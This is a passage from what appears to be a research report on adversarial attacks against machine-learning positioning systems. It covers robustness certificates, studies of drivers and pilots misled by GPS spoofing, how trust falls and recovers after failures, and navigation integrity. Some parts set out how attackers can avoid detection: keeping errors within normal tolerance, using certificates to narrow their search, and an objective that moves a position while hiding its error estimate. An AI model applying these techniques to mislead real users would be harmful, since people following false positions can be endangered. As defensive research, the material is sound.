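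$$g(x+\delta)-g(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+\xi)-g(x))(w-1)\big].$$

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the size of this average to the product of two standard deviations, that of the outputs and that of the weights:

$$|g(x+\delta)-g(x)|\le\sqrt{C}\,\sqrt{\exp(\|\delta\|_2^2/s^2)-1}.$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to $e$ and solving for the length of $\delta$ gives Zhang and Frank's variance-only certificate:

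$$R=s\sqrt{\ln\!\big(1+e^2/C\big)}.$$

As an illustration, take a network that outputs one coordinate from 520 signal strengths, rescaled to between 0 and 1. Let the noise be $s=0.1$, the output variance $C=4$ square metres and the tolerance $e=5$ metres. Then

$$R=0.1\sqrt{\ln(1+25/4)}\approx0.14.$$

Changing each of the 520 inputs by 0.02 gives a perturbation with an $\ell_2$ length of 0.46, which is outside the certified radius of 0.14. A perturbation of length 0.14 spread evenly over all the inputs changes each one by only 0.006, or about 0.6 decibels. Extending the radius to 0.46 with the same noise and variance would require a tolerance of about 66 kilometres, because the bound grows exponentially with the square of the perturbation's length. The certificate does cover an attack that changes only 20 readings by 2 decibels each, which has a length of 0.09.

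The example is optimistic in assuming a standard deviation of 2 metres. Noise of 0.1 randomly changes every reading by about 10 decibels, and few networks would keep their outputs that stable. FGSM moved the output of Patil's network by at least 161 metres. If the network's slopes stayed the same over the wider range, noise of this size would give a standard deviation of at least 35 metres, and the certified radius would shrink to 0.014.

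Zhang and Frank tighten the bound with the gradient $G$ of the smoothed output:

$$|g(x+\delta)-g(x)|\le\sqrt{C-s^2\|G\|_2^2}\,\sqrt{\exp(R^2/s^2)-1-R^2/s^2}+R\,\|G\|_2,$$

for any perturbation of length at most $R$. The last term is the movement that the known slope causes, and the rest allows for curvature. There is no simple formula for $R$, so a program tries different values until the right-hand side equals the tolerance. If the smoothed output in the example is locally flat, with $G=0$, the radius grows only from 0.14 to 0.15. With a tolerance of half a metre, it grows from 0.025 to 0.058. Gradient information therefore helps most when the tolerance is tight, as it would be for a factory robot.

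Another version also uses the average output and known limits on the output, such as the edges of a map. Zhang and Frank tested it on a network that estimates the rotation of handwritten digits. For a tolerance of 10 degrees, the mean certified radius was 0.210, compared with 0.120 for alpha-smoothing. For estimating age from faces, with a tolerance of six years, it was 2.15, compared with 0.82. Neither task involves localisation. The method handles only one output at a time, so a position with two coordinates needs two certificates. If each coordinate may move by up to 5 metres, the position may move by up to 7.1 metres.

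The certificates also depend on estimates of $C$ and $G$, which Zhang and Frank calculate from random samples using a statistical approximation that is exact only for infinitely many samples. When they attacked 100 images of digits with PGD, the attack found a successful perturbation inside the certified radius for two of them. For most of the others, the smallest successful perturbation was two to five times as long as the certified radius, so the bound is usually conservative.

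### What does a certificate leave out?

A certificate guarantees a limit on how far an attack can move the output, but the output may be wrong even without an attack. A network that reports the same location for every input has an unlimited certified radius but is useless. The noise used to enlarge the radius can also make neighbouring places harder to tell apart, so evaluations have to report clean accuracy alongside the radius.

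Certificates do not detect attacks. Cullen and colleagues make this point about classifiers, but it also applies to position estimates. If an attacker has already altered a fingerprint to match one from 50 metres away, the system can certify the wrong position as stable. The guarantee helps only if the attacker's change was smaller than the certified radius, and a system that receives only the altered input cannot check this. Cullen and colleagues add that an attacker who can see the certificates can use them to narrow the search for a successful attack.

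Many physical attacks are also too large in the $\ell_2$ norm for these guarantees to cover. A billboard that covers 100 by 100 pixels and changes each by 0.4 produces a change of length 40 in a single colour channel, about 180 times the largest radius possible in the camera tests. A rogue access point that raises one reading by 40 decibels produces a change of length 0.4, almost three times the radius in the Wi-Fi example. Rotating or shifting an image can also produce a very large change in this norm, even when a person would consider the movement small.

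### What do smoothing and formal verification cost?

The main weakness of randomised smoothing is time, according to *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024). Using fewer samples saves time but makes it harder to certify robust inputs. Zhang and Frank consider their approximation highly accurate with about 10,000 samples or more. At Sec5GLoc's speed of 1 millisecond per position on an ordinary processor, 10,000 samples would take 10 seconds for each certified position. Parallel hardware can reduce this time, but a phone that updates its position every second would struggle to keep up, and a camera network with a billion parameters would need far more computation.

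Formal verification analyses the network's calculations without sampling. One method, interval bound propagation, starts with a range for every input and calculates a range for each layer's outputs in turn. For the 520-input linear model, input ranges of plus or minus 0.02 give an output range of plus or minus 104 metres, which is exactly the worst case. In deeper networks the ranges become too wide because the method ignores how neurons' values depend on each other. If two neurons both equal $x$ and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the result is always zero, but interval propagation treats them as independent and gives a range twice as wide as that of $x$.

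Nguyen and Raff wrote in 2018 that it was not obvious how to adapt provable defences to regression, since those defences relied on the output staying the same. Interval bounds can avoid this problem because a user can check whether the output range fits within a chosen tolerance in metres. However, Cullen and colleagues report that these methods need too much time and memory to be feasible for complex networks or high-dimensional inputs. Camera pose networks are usually complex and take high-dimensional inputs, and verified results for full-size pose estimators remain scarce. Small networks that take short Wi-Fi fingerprints are more realistic candidates for verification.

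Another option is to limit the network's Lipschitz constant $K$, its steepest rate of change, in advance. This can be ten times faster than smoothing, but Cullen and colleagues note that it restricts the choice of network and often certifies smaller changes. For positioning, it can also prevent the estimate from keeping up with real movement, as demanding no change does. To guarantee that a perturbation of length 0.46 moves the estimate by no more than 5 metres, $K$ must be at most 11 metres per unit. Suppose a phone moves 2.6 metres, and this changes 20 readings by 2 decibels each. The input then moves by 0.09, so the estimate can move by only 1 metre.

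## Do people notice when a positioning system is wrong?

Drivers who follow a phone's directions through an unfamiliar city mostly do not notice when its position is wrong. In one simulator experiment, 38 of 40 drove to the wrong destination four times without recognising that the phone's position was false. In another, student pilots reacted to false readings within a minute, on average, but at first thought an instrument was broken. Both experiments imitated spoofing rather than an attack on a localisation network, so their relevance to adversarial examples depends on how similar the two kinds of error look to the user.

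### Trust is an attitude, reliance is behaviour

Much of the vocabulary comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, which can be a person or a machine, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is what the person then does, such as taking the turn the phone announces. They argue that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex to understand completely, which is true of positioning systems for nearly all their users.

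People can rely on a system too much or too little. Lee and See use "misuse" for relying on automation in conditions it was not built for, which is more commonly called overreliance, and "disuse" for rejecting automation that would have helped. Reliance is also often a matter of degree. A driver can follow the phone's route while reading every road sign, or follow it without looking up.

Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is in the current situation. If a phone's directions are right on 999 trips out of 1,000, a driver who trusts them almost completely is well calibrated on average, but will still go wrong on the one trip where they are wrong. To call that overtrust, a researcher would have to show that the driver could have known this trip was different.

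For the same reason, following a false position doesn't by itself measure trust. A driver who distrusts the phone may still follow it because they have no other source of directions, think a wrong turn won't matter much, or are doing what an experimenter asked. Drivers may also ignore a phone they trust because they know a shortcut. Measuring trust means asking people about it, ideally before and after the false position, and comparing their answers with what they did.

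*On Credibility Improvements for Automotive Navigation Systems* (Schaub, Hipp and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes credibility, which is whether people believe what a device tells them, from trust, which is whether they think they can depend on it. The paper describes two errors that earlier researchers had named. In a gullibility error, the driver believes a wrong instruction and acts on it. In an incredulity error, the driver rejects a correct one. A study that presents only false positions can count gullibility errors but not incredulity errors.

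### Forty drivers in an unfamiliar city

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *All Your GPS Are Belong To Us*, recruited 20 people in the United States and 20 in China and told them they were testing driving software. The participants used a keyboard and mouse to drive through a detailed model of Budapest on a 22-inch screen. Their task was to deliver a package by following Google Maps, which ran on a real phone in front of the screen and read out the directions, including the street names.

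During the drive, the phone lost its GPS signal for about 30 seconds. When the signal came back, the phone showed the car in the wrong place and gave directions from there. The researchers had chosen the false position so that the phone announced turns only where the road had them. The correct route used only local roads and the altered one included a highway, which was the one large discrepancy the researchers left for people to notice.

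Each participant made the same delivery up to four times, first on a rainy night, then on a clear night, a rainy day and a clear day. The attack was therefore easier to recognise each time. The test stopped as soon as the participant recognised it.

Thirty-eight of the 40 participants completed all four drives and ended up in the wrong place every time. The 95% confidence interval for that share is 83% to 99%, but this assumes a random sample of drivers, which the study did not have. Half of the participants had a background in computer science, 37 were 35 or younger, and 22 had been driving for less than three years. Zeng and colleagues argue that less technical people would be even easier to mislead. That is plausible, although experienced drivers may have more attention to spare for their surroundings.

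The two people who recognised the attack had both compared the phone's display with what they saw on the road. On his second drive, the American saw a petrol station beside the highway, but the phone showed him on a local road with no petrol station nearby. He then checked the street signs and found that the names didn't match the phone either. The Chinese participant noticed on the first drive, in the dark and the rain, that the phone showed a local road while the car was on a highway.

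The road type, street names and landmarks were also available as cues to the other 38. A survey before the drive helps to explain why they missed them. When asked what they rely on when navigating, with more than one answer allowed, 13 of the American participants chose voice prompts, 11 chose visual elements such as arrows and road shapes, and only 6 chose text such as street names. The Chinese answers were similar. The voice prompts and arrows were the parts that still fitted the road. One participant reported sometimes noticing road signs, but not when driving fast. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that these participants may also have found it hard to match Hungarian street names with the spoken ones.

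Almost everyone did notice the loss of signal, but they kept driving and followed the directions again once the signal returned. In interviews afterwards, 95% said they had experienced GPS faults in real life, such as lost signals and wrong positions. Only eight of the 40 could correctly explain what GPS spoofing is.

Ignoring the signal loss was not careless, because the base-rate arithmetic for software detectors also applies to people. Suppose phones lose their signal on 1 ordinary trip in 20, and 1 trip in 10,000 has a false position, always after the signal is lost. Then only about 1 signal loss in 500 is followed by a false position. A driver who stopped using the phone after every loss would nearly always give up good directions. A phone that shows a local road while the car is on a highway is much stronger evidence than a lost signal, because that rarely happens otherwise, except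 where two roads run side by side.

Zeng and colleagues surveyed how often people use navigation, which indicates reliance, but they did not measure trust. On a scale from 1 to 10, the American participants averaged 7.85 for unfamiliar places and 4.55 for familiar ones, and the Chinese participants averaged 10.0 and 3.93. The result therefore applies mainly to people in places they don't know. In the simulator, the participants were also told to follow the phone, and a wrong turn had no consequences for them. One said that the main difference from real driving was having nothing to be afraid of.

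The experiment had no comparison group that received correct directions, so it doesn't show how often people suspect a phone that is working correctly. The researchers also ran two tests on real roads, in which the car ended up 2.1 and 2.5 kilometres from its destination. But the driver was a researcher who knew about the attack, so those tests show only that the false directions arrived in time.

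The 95% figure is best read as measuring how hard the false route was to notice under these conditions. It is strong evidence that people can follow directions based on a false position for a whole journey when those directions match the road.

### Student pilots noticed, but blamed the instruments

Pilots learn to compare instruments with one another, which drivers rarely do. Durieux, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, tested 30 student pilots in a simulated Cessna 172, a small single-engine aircraft. Seven were beginners, 14 had a private licence, and nine had a commercial licence or an instructor rating. In a questionnaire beforehand, their confidence in GPS averaged 4.78 on a scale from 1 to 6, compared with 5.59 among professional pilots in an earlier study.

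Each pilot saw the flight plans in advance and then flew three short flights:

- On a flight from Naples to Fort Myers in Florida, the displayed distance, time and heading gradually became wrong. A pilot who followed them arrived at a different airport.
- On an approach to Tampa in poor visibility, the display showed too high a speed and a heading towards the parallel runway.
- Soon after take-off from Daytona Beach, the displayed speed dropped to zero.

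On average, the pilots took 46.7 seconds to respond. At about 103 knots, the speed implied by the first flight plan, an aircraft covers nearly 2.5 kilometres in that time. Beginners took 52 seconds, the middle group 47 and the most experienced 42, which is the order one would expect. Durieux and colleagues report this difference as highly significant, but the threshold they give for the test does not fit a comparison of 30 pilots in three groups, so the strength of the evidence is unclear.

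Pilots who responded to an anomaly did not always understand it. All of them seemed to assume at first that a radio or navigation instrument had failed. Some acted on a wrong diagnosis, for example by starting the procedure for an engine failure. Some reactions were dangerous, including approaches that were far too low and steep dives to regain speed that the aircraft had never lost. More experienced pilots had fewer bad outcomes and were more likely to radio for help when they were unsure.

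Suspecting an instrument was partly reasonable, however, because a real Cessna's airspeed reading comes from an air-pressure sensor, not from GPS. A pilot who sees it fall to zero has good reason to suspect a blocked or broken sensor, since false satellite signals would not normally cause that. The second and third flights are therefore better evidence of how pilots respond to contradictory instruments than of how they respond to false positions.

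The first flight is more relevant, but the researchers could not falsify the moving map on the second display. It kept showing the aircraft's true position, so any pilot who looked at it could see the aircraft leaving the planned route. Across the three flights, the pilots spent about 71% of their looking time on the main flight readings. Those who looked at these readings more took longer to detect the anomaly, but the correlation was weak (0.19) and accounts for less than 4% of the variation in detection time.

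The simulator also had no air traffic control and no alarms, both of which might have helped. It was harder than a real flight in some ways and easier in others, so the 46.7 seconds should not be applied to real cockpits.

The study shows that pilots' trust in GPS can differ from their reliance on it. The most experienced pilots expressed the most confidence in GPS, although the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.055), and they coped best when it was wrong. Less experienced pilots expressed less confidence, yet the researchers more often saw them keep relying on GPS readings that other instruments contradicted. Pilots who rated themselves more aware of the risks of GPS also tended to express more confidence in it, with a correlation of 0.71. Knowing how a system fails may let people trust it the rest of the time, which would explain this correlation. But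 a single observer classified the pilots' behaviour using unvalidated categories, and Durieux and colleagues describe these observations as exploratory. They asked about trust only before the flights, so they could not measure whether the false readings changed it.

### When the position is right but the guidance is false

Route guidance can mislead people even when the position on the map is correct. Waniek, Raman and colleagues (2020) surveyed 3,301 people online for *Traffic networks are vulnerable to disinformation attacks*. They showed participants a text message that reported an accident on a named road and advised them to take another route. Participants rated how likely they were to follow the advice and to forward the message to friends, each on a scale from 0 to 10. 89% answered 6 or higher for following the advice, and 55% did so for forwarding the message.

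*The Impact of Potentially Realistic Fabricated Road Sign Messages on Route Change* reports a study of false messages on electronic road signs. Participants' responses depended on the message and on their attitudes and socioeconomic standing. Drivers who were more likely to change route were also more likely to slow down, so a false sign could disturb traffic before anyone changed route.

These ratings are stated intentions, and Waniek and colleagues note that real behaviour may differ. A rating of 6 out of 10 does not mean a 60% chance of turning off the road. Sensible people would likely also give high ratings without particularly trusting the sender. A detour usually adds a few minutes, while a blocked road can add an hour, so avoiding the road can be worthwhile even if the message is probably false.

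Drivers may never find out that such a message was false. Waniek and colleagues simulated a day of traffic in Chicago with false alerts at ten locations and half of all drivers complying. About 9% of drivers arrived later than they would have without the alerts, but 7% arrived sooner, because rerouting some cars freed roads for others. Drivers can't tell how long the other route would have taken. A false position is easier to discover, because drivers eventually see whether they have reached their destination.

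Ka and Ukkusuri also studied how drivers respond to manipulated guidance in *Route guidance attacks in cyber transportation networks* (2025), which they describe as a user-centred study of behavioural sensitivity. In *Day-to-Day Traffic Network Modeling under Route-Guidance Misinformation* (2026), they observe that such research rarely follows how drivers adapt over several days. Exposing people to false guidance once can show whether they follow it, but not whether they would keep following it after several bad trips.

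### What accidents add

Participants in a simulator know they are safe, whereas the people in accident reports were in real danger. Lin, Kuehl and colleagues (2017) collected 158 detailed news reports of catastrophic incidents with navigation devices for *Understanding "Death by GPS"*. The incidents include 52 deaths, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 52 "Deaths caused by GPS"*.

Many of these incidents were not caused by a false position. Wrong or missing map data caused more than half of the deadly ones, according to Literary Hub's *On Death by GPS and the Search for a Safer Navigation System*. If a map shows a ferry line as a road, for instance, the device can locate the car exactly and still direct it into the water. In milder cases, the user makes the mistake. heise online mentions a couple bound for Denmark who mistyped the name of a ferry port and ended up on the wrong German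 island.

As with a false position, the view through the windscreen contradicted the device in these cases, and the drivers carried on. The Swiss National Science Foundation's *Preventing GPS-caused traffic chaos* describes a hiking trail near Herisau where cars and delivery vans keep getting stuck on a steep gravel road closed to vehicles, because drivers follow their devices instead of the signs. So a visible contradiction does not always stop people. News reports can't show how often it does, because they don't cover the drivers who saw the gravel and turned round.

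Ordinary use may teach drivers to overlook contradictions. Schaub and colleagues describe a test in which five navigation devices ran side by side in one car. An announcement counted as false if it conflicted with the driver's intended route. By that definition, 41% of announcements were false but expected, and another 2% were false and unexpected. Two of the five test drives included deliberate detours, so the combined 43% is not the devices' error rate. The devices are also old. Still, a driver who often hears "turn around" while deliberately heading for a café may learn that a mismatch between device and road is usually harmless.

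False positions reach people outside laboratories. Durieux and colleagues report a recent surge of GPS spoofing against aircraft, and they modelled their first flight on a real case that *Le Monde* covered in November 2024. Waniek and colleagues recount how someone carrying a number of phones along a road made Google Maps show heavy traffic there and send other users elsewhere. The attacks on localisation networks in the earlier chapters were run on researchers' own equipment, on recorded data or in simulation. Their results were reported in metres and success rates, so they don't show how users behaved.

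### Do these findings carry over to adversarial examples?

A user who sees only a dot on a map cannot tell what went wrong behind it. Let $d$ be everything the display shows during a journey, $s$ the surroundings that the user can see, and $c$ the cause of the error. If the user has no other clue to the cause, then

$$P(\text{notices}\mid d,s,c)=P(\text{notices}\mid d,s).$$

How likely people are to notice an error depends on the path of the dot and on the surroundings, not on whether the cause is spoofed signals or an attacked network. The driving study therefore applies to adversarial examples to the extent that they would move the dot in a similar way.

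Size is the simplest thing to compare. Suppose a phone shows 100 metres of a site across a screen 65 millimetres wide. The attacks in the earlier chapters would move the dot by these distances:

| Attack | Increase in error (metres) | Movement on the screen (millimetres) |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider's radio signal against DLoc | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| Altered Wi-Fi signals in a meeting room | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| Patterned billboard, largest shift | 33 | 21 |
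| Edited fingerprints on a university campus | About 200 | 130 |

Nobody would see the first shift, and the second would look like ordinary inaccuracy. No human study is needed to conclude that people will miss errors this small, although a machine that depends on the position may still fail. The campus error, by contrast, would move the dot off the screen.

Whether people notice a position error depends as much on its path as on its size. In the driving study, the dot jumped once and then moved smoothly along real streets. The billboard attack comes fairly close to this. A human driver would see the dot lag further and further behind and would hear turn instructions too late. Most drivers would probably blame a slow phone. Slow drift in visual odometry would look similar, at least until the dot left the road.

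Attacks that treat each measurement separately would look quite different. In Patil's attack on fingerprints, the direction of the error can change from one fix to the next, so the dot might leap from one side of the campus to the other. In Malone and colleagues' attack on place recognition, very large errors on some images accounted for most of the effect, so the dot would mostly stay near the right place but occasionally jump several streets away. Zeng's participants accepted one jump after a loss of signal, but that is little guide to what people would do if the dot jumped every few seconds.

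The rest of the positioning system can make such errors harder to notice. If the display shows the average of the last ten fixes, a single error of 200 metres moves the dot by only 20 metres while that fix stays in the average. Averaging reduces the harm, but it also makes an absurd position believable, which makes the case more like the driving study.

It is also hard to fake a convincing journey with an adversarial attack. Zeng and colleagues could set the phone's position freely and fit the false route to the street plan, but an attacker who perturbs a network's input has less control. In the meeting-room experiment, about 74% of targeted attacks on one network put the estimate within 0.75 metres of the chosen false position. If each attack succeeded independently at that rate, ten in a row would succeed only 5% of the time. The 95% figure from the driving study is therefore probably too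 high for most attacks on localisation networks.

The drivers ignored a 30-second loss of signal that could have warned them. An adversarial example need not interrupt positioning at all, so an attacker can avoid giving users even that warning.

The surroundings also differ. Someone walking through a hospital can stop and read a room number, while a driver at speed would struggle to read a street sign. But two corridors may look the same, and a highway rarely looks like a side street. The comparison with spoofing is closest for people who can't see the surroundings, such as a dispatcher following a delivery robot on a map. The dispatcher sees only the dot and would have no reason to doubt it if the error changed smoothly.

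People may notice an error that flickers or contradicts the surroundings and still draw the wrong conclusion. The pilots saw that something was wrong and suspected an instrument. Phone users would probably suspect poor reception, wait for the dot to settle and then follow it again, as the drivers did after the signal loss. This works if the fault is brief, but not if an attack is still under way when the dot settles.

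Zeng and colleagues suggest that software could detect a wrong position by comparing landmarks and street signs in camera images with the map, a comparison the two alert drivers made by eye. They add that nobody knew how well such a check would withstand adversarial changes. The later attacks on camera localisation make that a serious concern, because a network that checks the satellite position can itself be attacked.

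## How does trust change after a failure, and what should the user be told?

People usually lose more trust after one error than they gain from one success. Later successes restore much of the lost trust, though not always all of it. No experiment appears to have measured this with adversarial examples against a localisation network, so the evidence comes from studies of decision aids, traffic information, robots and automated cars. These changes in trust affect what a positioning system should display, because a warning can prevent harm but can also reduce trust if the position was correct.

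### How far does trust fall, and how fast does it recover?

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, measured trust after every success and failure. They first showed 75 people a series of pictures. In each of 40 trials, participants then chose which of two images they had seen before, received a recommendation from an automated aid, chose again and learned whether their final answer was correct. They then rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time.

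A wrong recommendation lowered trust by 3.7 to 5.0 points on average, and a correct one raised it by 1.2 to 1.9. In trials where participants gave the same answers, trust fell more after a wrong recommendation than it rose after a correct one, with a medium effect size (Cohen's d of 0.66 and 0.62). It therefore took about three correct recommendations to make up for a wrong one. By the last trial, trust averaged 57 for the least reliable aid and 82 for the most reliable.

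The loss of trust also depended on the consequences of the error. Among participants whose first answer was right, bad advice lowered trust by 5.0 points if they ended up with the wrong answer and by 3.7 if they ended up with the right one (d = 0.36). Similarly, a driver who notices a false position and still arrives on time may lose less trust in the system than one who misses a flight because of it.

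Traffic information is closer to positioning. For the Federal Highway Administration's *Development of Human Factors Guidelines for Advanced Traveler Information Systems* (1998), researchers tested 48 drivers in a route-guidance simulator with traffic reports that were 100%, 71% or 43% accurate. Trust fell after inaccurate reports and recovered after accurate ones, but recovered less when errors were more frequent. At 43% accuracy, drivers trusted their own judgement more than the system. Errors did more harm in Seattle, which the drivers knew, than in an invented city with the same road layout.

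*Driver Reaction to Unreliable Traffic Information* describes an earlier experiment on the same simulator, in which drivers paid 10 cents for each traffic report. Their trust fell when the reports were only 77% accurate, but they kept relying on them, spending as much as they did on fully accurate ones. The agency recommends an accuracy above 70%, but its reports only distinguished light traffic from heavy, and a positioning system that was badly wrong 30% of the time would be useless.

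Trust can also recover quickly. In *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021), people watched 20 videos of automated driving. Their trust dropped sharply when a video showed a failure and rose again at the next video without one. *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024) reports that trust in a robot that helps people bathe returned almost to its starting level even though the robot kept making mistakes. The researchers could not explain this but suggested that the mistakes may have seemed minor.

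### Does it matter whether people see the error or learn its cause?

People can only lose trust over an error they know about. Yang's participants found out after every trial whether there had been an error, whereas most of the drivers Zeng and colleagues misled never recognised that the position was false. An unnoticed attack may therefore leave trust intact and the user just as exposed to the next one.

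Alam, Sabaliauskaite and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centric Impacts of Cyberattacks on Autonomous Vehicle User Interactions*, compared a subtle attack with an obvious one. Fifty people rode in a simulated robo-taxi through a replica of Coventry. On one ride nothing went wrong, on another the car changed its route without notice, and on a third a ransom demand locked the car's tablet. Trust averaged 3.42 out of 5 after the normal ride, 2.79 after the route change and 2.62 after the ransom demand.

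Both falls were larger than one standard deviation of the ratings for the normal ride (0.48), and they did not differ significantly between the two attacks. Perceived safety did depend on the attack, at 2.64 after the route change and 2.29 after the ransom demand. Many passengers evidently noticed the route change. Alam and colleagues recruited people locally, so some of them probably knew the streets, unlike Zeng's drivers in Budapest.

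Trust ratings and behaviour can also diverge. In *Under pressure*, Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell (2023) gave drivers a word puzzle to do in a simulated automated car. On one drive, the display failed to show the turn signals. On another, a ransom demand appeared on the touchscreen, though the car kept driving normally. Among the 37 people who finished, rated trust did not differ significantly between drives. But 32 drivers returned to the puzzle after the turn-signal failure, and only 24 after the ransom demand. Nine took control after the demand, and one of them crashed four seconds later.

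*Understanding drivers' trust after software malfunctions and cyber intrusions of digital displays* reports a similar simulator study in which rated trust did fall, and fell most after the visible attack. The ratings therefore conflict between studies, but drivers' behaviour suggests that an alarming message can make people stop relying on a function that still works.

An explanation can reduce the loss of trust, but its content matters. *The Effects of Interaction Conflicts, Levels of Automation, and Frequency of Automation* (2023) cites research in which people lost less trust in a system that behaved unexpectedly if it explained its decisions. In *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025), participants encountered a hazard with a human or robot partner. Their views of the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity all recovered if it said it had failed to detect the danger, but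 only their view of its ability recovered if it said it had knowingly taken the fastest route despite the risk.

Blaming an attacker, unlike admitting an error or a choice, places responsibility on someone outside the system. *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?* describes mixed evidence on whether machines benefit from accepting responsibility. Users who hear that someone attacked their phone's positioning might excuse the phone, or they might decide it is insecure. These experiments don't show which reaction is more likely.

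Apologies help only a little after a failure. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), trust in a construction robot rose to 76.5 after it delivered materials successfully and fell to 57.0 after a failure. After an apology and a sad face, trust rose to 65.6, recovering 44% of the loss, though some of that might have returned anyway. A meta-analysis by Esterwood and Robert, reported in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025), addresses this problem by including only studies with a comparison group in which the robot made no attempt to repair trust. Across 22 studies and 3,763 participants, apologies and explanations worked best, but the overall effect was so small that Esterwood considers it of no practical use.

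### A simulated city under attack for 50 days

Most of these experiments lasted two hours or less. The day-to-day model by Ka and Ukkusuri covers months, but its drivers are simulated. They cross the same city every day using an app that shows travel times. An attacker makes every route through ten central road links look faster than it is. If the real travel time is $c$ and the attack strength is $\gamma$, the app shows $(1-\gamma)c$.

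For each group of drivers, the model stores two numbers, $\alpha$ for evidence that the app is accurate and $\beta$ for evidence that it is not. Trust is

$$T=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta},$$

and after each day the model updates the evidence:

$$\alpha_{\text{new}}=0.95\,\alpha+w_s\,\xi,\qquad \beta_{\text{new}}=0.95\,\beta+w_f\,(1-\xi).$$

Here $\xi$ is 1 if the app's average error that day was below six minutes and 0 if above. The factor 0.95 makes old evidence fade. For drivers who rely heavily on the app, $w_s$ is 0.1 and $w_f$ is 0.5, so a bad day adds five times as much evidence as a good one. When these drivers learn from a day's travel, they give the app a weight of $0.7\,T$ and their own experience a weight of $1 - 0.7\,T$.

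Suppose a long accurate period has brought $\alpha$ to 2 and $\beta$ to 0, so trust is 1. After one bad day, $\alpha$ is 1.9, $\beta$ is 0.5, and trust drops to 0.79. Trust falls below a half on the fourth bad day. After 50 bad days it is about 0.02, and it then takes 34 good days to rise above a half again.

Ka and Ukkusuri ran the full model on the road network of Sioux Falls, a US city, with an attack from day 51 to day 100. At a strength of 0.7, the attack raised total travel time by 31.6% if trust stayed fixed, but by only 2.8% if trust could fall, because drivers stopped following the app. At a strength of 0.3, the increase was about 6% in both cases.

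The six-minute tolerance explains the difference. On the first day, the app's average error is about $536\gamma$ seconds, where $\gamma$ is the attack strength. At a strength of 0.3, the error is 161 seconds, well below the 360-second tolerance, so drivers never lose trust. At 0.7, it is 375 seconds, just above the tolerance. With the strongest attack, traffic returned to normal as soon as the attack ended, but trust took about 77 days to recover. During that time, drivers gave too little weight to an app that was accurate again.

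These results describe only the model, whose trust parameters Ka and Ukkusuri call illustrative and did not fit to field data. The model assumes that errors count for more than successes, so it cannot be evidence that they do. The 77-day figure depends heavily on how quickly old evidence loses weight, and in the experiments on people, trust often rose again within one session. Real drivers are also unlikely to switch from ignoring an error to resenting it when it reaches exactly six minutes. The idea of a tolerance is still useful for thinking about adversarial examples, because an attacker who keeps each error within what users consider normal gives them no reason for suspicion.

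### A point, a circle, a warning or no position

A positioning system can show its estimate as a single point, which gives no indication of uncertainty. It can draw an accuracy circle around the point, as navigation apps such as Google Maps usually do, according to *Toward Regression-based Estimation of Localization Errors in Fingerprinting-based Localization*. It can also add a warning or show no position.

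The size of a circle means little without a probability. If errors to the east and to the north are independent and bell-shaped, each with standard deviation $\sigma$, the true position lies within a distance $r$ of the estimate with probability

$$1-e^{-r^2/(2\sigma^2)}.$$

For $\sigma=5$ metres, a 68% circle has a radius of 7.5 metres and a 95% circle has a radius of 12.2 metres. Both circles describe the same estimate, but a user who doesn't know which one the app draws may think the smaller one is more precise. If an attack moves the point by 33 metres without enlarging the circle, the user is well outside it, and the small circle makes the false position look trustworthy.

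Showing a second source next to the first may not be enough to alert users to an error. In the driving-simulator study *Effect of multiple traffic information sources on route choice*, participants received traffic information from a sign above the road, an in-car device or both. Their trust in the information rose when they had more than one source, whether or not the sources agreed, and they mostly followed their preferred source even when the other contradicted it. If people treat positions in the same way, showing two position estimates on a map could increase trust without leading anyone to act on the difference between them. A display may need to state plainly that the sources disagree.

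Withholding the position stops people from acting on a false one, but it also hides a correct one whenever there is a false alarm. It also may not make people cautious afterwards. The drivers in Zeng's study went back to following the directions as soon as their lost signal returned.

### Integrity is stricter than accuracy

Aviation needs more than a circle that is usually right. A pilot descending through cloud has to know that the position error is small enough for the approach, or receive an alert in time. Satellite navigation calls this integrity and describes it with three quantities:

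- The *alert limit* is the largest position error that the operation can tolerate.
- The *integrity risk* is the highest acceptable probability that the error exceeds the limit without a timely alert.
- The *protection level* is a bound that the receiver calculates for its current error. The true error may exceed it only with a probability as small as the integrity risk allows.

The receiver cannot measure its true error, so it compares the protection level with the alert limit. If the protection level is larger, the receiver must not provide the position for that operation.

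A train on a straight track might have an alert limit of 25 metres and an integrity risk of 1 in 10 million. If errors along the track are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4 metres, the protection level is 5.33 × 4, or 21.3 metres. This is below the alert limit, so the train may use the position. If the standard deviation grows to 5 metres, the protection level rises to 26.7 metres and the receiver has to declare the position unusable, even though the error is probably below 10 metres.

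This simple calculation assumes that nothing has failed. Real receivers also allow for a faulty satellite, typically by checking whether the measurements from different satellites agree. A spoofer who imitates all the satellites consistently can pass that check, so a protection level that allows only for natural faults does not bound the position error during an attack.

A learned error estimate is weaker still. Lemic and colleagues trained models to predict the error of a Wi-Fi position from the signal strengths used to estimate that position. In a simulated office with four access points, the best model predicted the error about 25% more accurately than assuming the building's average error. Adding the estimated position as an input raised this to about 40%. This improves the accuracy circle but doesn't provide a protection level.

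One obstacle is the number of tests needed to show that an error bound rarely fails. If a bound holds in all $n$ independent tests, its failure rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. Lemic and colleagues generated 5,000 data points. Even if a bound had held for all of them, its failure rate could be as high as about 1 in 1,700. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10 million would take about 30 million tests without a failure.

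As with *CondUQ*, an attack also affects both the position and its error estimate. If $f$ is the positioning network and $e$ the predicted error, an attacker with access to both can search for the perturbation that maximises

$$\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|-\lambda\,e(x+\delta).$$

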